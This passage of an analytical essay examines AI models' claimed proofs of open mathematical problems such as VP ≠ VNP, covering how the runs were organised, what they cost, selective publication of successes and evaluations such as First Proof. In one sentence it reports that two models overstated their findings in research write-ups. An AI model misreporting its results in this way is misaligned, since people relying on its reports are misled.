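| Navier–Stokes | Internal, stronger than GPT-6 Astra | About 10,000 | 88 hours, plus 17 for Lean | 130 billion output tokens, several million dollars | Choice of problems, moving agents, sharing results |

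In the three discoveries with a detailed record, many agents began by trying different approaches. The companies kept these agents apart at first so they would not all adopt the same attractive but wrong idea, then passed promising results between them. The agents on the Fermat project shared their work from the start, which made sense because they already knew the route. In the zeta and cycle double cover runs, separate agents also tried to refute any candidate proof, usually by attacking a particular step.

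People chose the target and did not let the model stop early. Sumner and OpenAI's prompt writers did this in very different ways, and Anthropic's staff did it in a third way when they looked for weaknesses in cryptography. Willison quotes Anthropic's staff telling the model that they were "not looking for low hanging fruit".

It is unclear how much such prompts help, because neither company has published a comparison of the same model on the same problem with and without them. Anthropic suggests that Claude may have learned from its training data that open problems are hard and that AI models are limited. If so, a model may give up on a problem it could solve, and a firm instruction to continue would help. In the zeta paper, Claude judges that encouragement led it to search more broadly but was no substitute for checking.

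Willison calculates that 300 billion output tokens would cost 15 million dollars at GPT-6 Astra's list price of 50 dollars per million. At that rate, the zeta result would cost about 1,600 dollars, the Fermat project 300,000 dollars and Navier–Stokes 6.5 million dollars. These figures allow only a rough comparison because Claude has different prices, the agents also read a great deal of text, which costs extra, and a company pays less than list price to run its own model.

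The amount of computing also doesn't depend simply on how famous a problem is or how long it was open. The cycle double cover conjecture was open for about 50 years, and then AI proved it in less than an hour. The Fermat project used nearly 200 times as many tokens as the zeta result, although mathematicians have known a proof since 1995. Writing out every step in Lean can evidently take much more computing than finding a new argument.

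### What this suggests about the VP ≠ VNP runs

Both companies probably used many agents and had some of them try to refute the others' arguments, since they did so in earlier searches. A person probably chose the problem, though for Anthropic's proof that person need not have been a mathematician, because Sumner was not one. OpenAI may well have started with easier problems, as it did with Navier–Stokes. Its October results on determinants and on circuits with few layers would have been natural choices, and it could have given its agents those proofs before they tried the full conjecture.

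The finished zeta proof also doesn't show how it was found. E2's brief was to count negative eigenvalues, but the successful argument counts positive ones. Readers can tell that Claude started with a different goal only from the appendix and the transcripts. The exponent 4/3 in Anthropic's VP ≠ VNP proof could likewise have come from a later request to improve a weaker bound, like the step from one half to two thirds.

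A long reference list can also come mostly from checks made after the discovery. E2 had no internet access and recalled the closest published result from memory. Other subagents later found the paper containing that result, and the session downloaded 54 papers to check that E2's result was new.

If people did help with VP ≠ VNP, these cases suggest that they made a well-timed request, like Sumner's for two thirds, or strategic decisions, like those OpenAI's staff made during the Navier–Stokes run.

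Any estimate of what the VP ≠ VNP proofs cost depends on which other proofs they are compared with. Anthropic's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is close in subject and date, and its 14 million output tokens would cost about 700 dollars at the rate above. OpenAI's August bound for the permanent cost less than 2,000 dollars. These two cases suggest that the VP ≠ VNP proofs were cheap. But OpenAI spent millions when it wanted to solve another famous problem quickly, and VP ≠ VNP was an obvious target for a similar effort.

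The cost of the Lean versions is slightly easier to estimate. The Fermat project used about 460 output tokens per line of code. At that rate, Anthropic's 73,000 lines would take about 34 million tokens and cost roughly $1,700, while OpenAI's 440,000 lines would take about 200 million tokens and cost roughly $10,000. The true figures could be several times higher or lower, because the Fermat code contains a lot of repetition and automatically generated text, and the agents had a published proof to follow. The estimate also excludes the cost of finding the arguments.

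The amount of computation used in failed attempts is also unknown. OpenAI used 300 billion tokens in its September effort, and more than half went to problems other than Navier–Stokes. If either company tried VP ≠ VNP several times with earlier models, or ran it alongside dozens of other problems, the successful run may account for only a small part of the total computation behind the proof.

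## How often such attempts succeed

All the cases so far are successes that a company chose to publish. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calls such results an "existence proof" in *About FrontierMath*, its guide to a set of open problems. They show that AI can do important mathematical research, but measuring how often it succeeds would also require knowing how many problems the companies tried.

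### The October release

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 is the largest for which an approximate number of attempts is known. It contains 722 manuscripts in 372 groups. *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that a group can include a main finding, supporting arguments or alternative proofs, and that the model attempted about 4,000 research problems. The next day, Fortnow wrote in *Open No More* (2026) that if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had made more progress in 24 hours than in the previous three decades, and that the AI had solved under 10 per cent of the problems given to it.

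The rate depends on what counts as a success. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27 per cent.

| What counts as a success | Number | Share of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Every manuscript | 722 | 18% |
| Every group of results | 372 | 9.3% |
| Only full solutions | About 234 | 5.9% |

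The first row is misleading because two proofs of the same theorem solve only one problem. The groups are not fully separate successes either. For example, the October proof that no algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions depends on two other new results from the same release.

OpenAI's announcement refers readers to the repository for statistics on attempted problems. Neither the announcement nor the news reports explain how the company chose the 4,000 problems. If its staff picked ones that looked promising, the model would probably do worse on a random sample of open problems. Leech and colleagues contrast the October rate with the 45 per cent in an earlier OpenAI announcement. The company's models are unlikely to have become so much worse, so the problems on the earlier list were probably easier, or the model had more time for each one.

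Effort also varied between problems in the October release. OpenAI says it did not use its standard procedure for the zeta function result, which rules out zeros with real part above 7/8. The model probably had far more computing power for this problem than for most of the others, so the result is weak evidence of what a typical attempt achieves.

Outsiders can't measure the success rate of an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the advisory group OpenAI consulted had asked AI developers to stop testing proprietary models on advanced math problems. OpenAI refused, saying it needs such tests to develop tools for science.

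### Why the number of attempts matters

OpenAI's 372 published results don't by themselves show how often its model succeeds, because the papers would be identical whether it had tried 400 problems or 4,000. If it had tried only 400, the model would have solved 93 per cent of them, and a mathematician with a similar problem could expect it to succeed. With 4,000 attempts, the rate is 9.3 per cent, and the mathematician should expect it to fail.

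Errors in the papers affect the success rate much less. OpenAI withdrew three papers and had repaired 14 others by 10 October. If a tenth of the 372 results turned out to be wrong, the rate would fall only from 9.3 to 8.4 per cent.

Failed attempts also add to the cost. OpenAI's figure of three hours of ChatGPT Pro use is for an average result, so it excludes them. Leech and colleagues convert those three hours very roughly to $100 to $1,000. If a failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, OpenAI spent $1,100 to $11,000 for each group of results it published.

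OpenAI gave a price for the ten results of August but, as Willison pointed out at the time, did not say how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without solving them. theHigherGeometer (2026), a pseudonymous account on the social network Mathstodon, quoted a rumour that the company had tried about 500 problems, which would be a success rate of 2 per cent. At up to 2,000 dollars per attempt, each published result would then have cost up to 100,000 dollars. No better evidence for the number of problems tried has appeared.

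A rate of 9.3 per cent can also mean two different things. The model might have a 9.3 per cent chance on every problem, so that success is largely luck. Ten independent attempts would then solve a given problem 62 per cent of the time, since

$$1 - (1 - 0.093)^{10} \approx 0.62.$$

Or the model might always solve the same 9.3 per cent of the problems and never solve the rest, so more attempts wouldn't help. The truth is probably somewhere in between. OpenAI could find out by running the model several times on the same problems, and could publish the results.

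The two proofs of VP ≠ VNP are a hint that luck played a limited part. If luck had decided which problems were solved, a second model with the same ability would have had only a 9.3 per cent chance of solving this one too. But two models are bound to solve some of the same problems if both companies try enough of them. If each model had tried the same 4,000 problems and solved a random 9.3 per cent, they would have had about 35 solutions in common. Anthropic has not disclosed how many open problems its models have tried, so it is hard to tell how surprising it is that both models solved this one.

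### Tests with problems fixed in advance

One way to avoid selective publication is to choose the problems before the attempts begin and report every outcome. First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, has done this three times in 2026. Its problems come from the contributors' research, and each has a proof that the contributor has not yet published. A model therefore can't look up the proof, but the organizers know that one exists.

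The first batch, in February, was informal. The organizers released ten problems whose proofs were at most five pages long, let anyone work on them for a week, and then published their solutions. They did not grade the answers or check how much help the AI systems received.

OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company ran an internal model on all ten problems and believed at least five of the answers were very likely correct. It had also believed the answer to problem 2, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and other people's analysis. OpenAI acknowledged that its staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts. For some problems, they ran the model a few times and chose the best answer themselves.

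Such choices can raise a score considerably. If a model solves a problem in 30 per cent of attempts, at least one of three independent attempts will be right about 66 per cent of the time, and a person who recognizes the right answer can report a success. The score of five out of ten therefore probably overstates how often the model would have succeeded alone on its first attempt. OpenAI described the process as less clean than a properly controlled evaluation.

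For *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues removed these choices by running the systems themselves. They tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses, which are programs that call existing models many times and combine the answers. Each system had one attempt at each problem, with 24 hours for all ten and no human help. About 30 experts graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. For seven of the ten problems, at least one answer was correct or needed only minor revisions.

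The organizers had also chosen problems that would be hard for AI. They tried each candidate on several public models, none of which solved any of the final ten. They dropped two candidates because the answers followed quickly from published results. The scores may therefore understate how well the systems would do on typical research questions of similar length.

The time people had spent on a problem did not reliably predict whether AI could solve it. Larry Guth had needed about two weeks, at a third of his working time, for a problem that no system made substantial progress on. But one system solved a problem about random processes that had taken three other mathematicians four to five weeks, and its new approach impressed the referees. The systems did best when a problem resembled something in the literature. Three of them solved a problem about folded strips by adapting its author's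 published proof of a similar theorem.

The referees often found that an answer covered the routine steps in detail but skipped the hardest one. Some answers cited a paper that did not contain the claimed result. Lean, which checked the proofs of VP ≠ VNP, rejects a proof with such a gap.

The third batch took place in October, with proofs of up to 12 pages. First Proof (2026) reports that every problem was solved by at least one system, apart from issues with citations and exposition. The table compares the two systems for which the paper gives scores and costs in both batches. One is ProofCouncil, an academic team's harness, and the other is OpenAI's best public model at the time, without a harness.

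| System | June: solved | June: cost | October: solved | October: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 7 of 10 | $3,200 | 9 of 10 | $1,888 |
| OpenAI's model | 5 of 10 | $117 | 7 of 10 | $36 |

The samples are small, so a system that solves half of all such problems would still get at least seven out of ten about 17 per cent of the time. The problems also changed between batches, and the two rows are not independent because ProofCouncil uses OpenAI's model as one of several. Still, costs fell while scores rose, even though the organizers allowed longer proofs. A system built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, cost about 2,000 dollars and made major errors in every answer.

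The First Proof scores are far above the 9.3 per cent of the October release, although OpenAI's internal model was probably stronger than the public one. The scores are probably higher because every First Proof problem is known to have a short proof, whereas an open problem may need a much longer proof or an idea that nobody has had. VP ≠ VNP was an open problem and its proofs are much longer, so the lower rate is more relevant.

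Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems is a fixed list of unsolved problems. Mathematicians proposed problems that had resisted serious attempts, and an editorial board judged how interesting each one was. A computer must be able to check the solution without anyone having to read a proof. This requirement suits problems whose answer is an object, such as a counterexample or a construction, better than lower bounds like VP ≠ VNP, whose answer is a proof. It would also exclude many of the results OpenAI's model produced in October, since only 78 of the 372 were counterexamples.

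### Failed attempts on VP versus VNP

Neither company is known to have disclosed a failed attempt on VP versus VNP. OpenAI may well have made one, because the conjecture would be an obvious choice for a list of 4,000 research problems. If it was on that list, the model failed to prove it under the standard procedure only weeks before the date OpenAI gives for its proof.

Such a quick change would not be unusual. OpenAI's model was still in training during the first batch of First Proof. It had solved two problems when the researcher James Lee first tried it, and OpenAI judged that it solved at least three more over the following days. A company that tries each new version of a model on the same list of unsolved problems will eventually solve some of them. The announcement then describes the successful run, and outsiders don't learn about the earlier ones.

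Attempts on famous problems don't seem to have been less likely to succeed in October. Leech and colleagues count 90 of the results among the 500 open problems that AI models rank as the most important in mathematics. Even if OpenAI tried all 500, it succeeded on 18 per cent of them, about twice the overall rate. The company may have spent more on famous problems, as it apparently did on the zeta function, or these problems may be easier for a model because so much has been written about them.

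A record of failed attempts would help explain how the models found the proofs. If the same model had failed 50 times on VP ≠ VNP before it succeeded, the proof would have depended on a rare idea and a lot of computing. If older models had always failed and the new one had succeeded on its first attempt, the better explanation would be that the model had improved.

### Research without a proof checker

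A high success rate in mathematics may not carry over to other research. A model can test a lemma in Lean, but in most sciences it has to run an experiment, which takes time and money and may give an unclear answer.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Despite experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15 per cent of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models also overstated their findings in their write-ups. Lean would reject a proof that claimed more than it showed, but checking a research report requires someone to repeat the experiments.

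Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weaker evidence that models can invent one. The same problem affects VP ≠ VNP, because future models will have been trained on the proofs.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) reached a similar conclusion by testing agents on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. The difficulty evidently lay more in deciding what to test and what the results meant than in writing and running the code. The VP ≠ VNP models had less to decide, because they started from a precise conjecture.

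Two questions are too few to establish a rate. An agent that succeeded on 9.3 per cent of research questions, like OpenAI's model on open problems in mathematics, would fail on both about 82 per cent of the time. These failures therefore do not show that agents are worse at AI research than OpenAI's model was at those problems. Epoch AI's result is more informative because it measures partial success, but it covers only one task.

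The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the opposing case in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026). Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

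Some evidence from mathematics supports Patel, because the models' progress has not depended entirely on Lean. The First Proof referees graded ordinary written proofs, and the scores still rose. Claude also found its zeta result before anyone worked on a Lean version. Skills such as abandoning a bad plan and checking one's own work for errors should be useful in any field.

But even without Lean, a proof is either right or wrong, and an expert can usually tell which from the text alone. Finding out whether a training method is better takes experiments, and researchers can disagree for years about whether a question was worth asking. Developers can train a model on thousands of mathematical problems with clear answers, while examples of successful open-ended research are scarcer and harder to grade. These differences are a reason to expect slower progress outside mathematics, though they don't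 show how much slower.

Patel's forecast is more likely to come true in AI research than in most other fields, because a computer can run the experiments and measure the gain. The models in Epoch AI's test had that advantage and still fell far short. They were also older than the models that proved VP ≠ VNP, and in mathematics a few months made a large difference. Repeating the test with one of the November models, on a training method too recent for it to know, would give much better evidence of whether its mathematical ability carries over to AI research.
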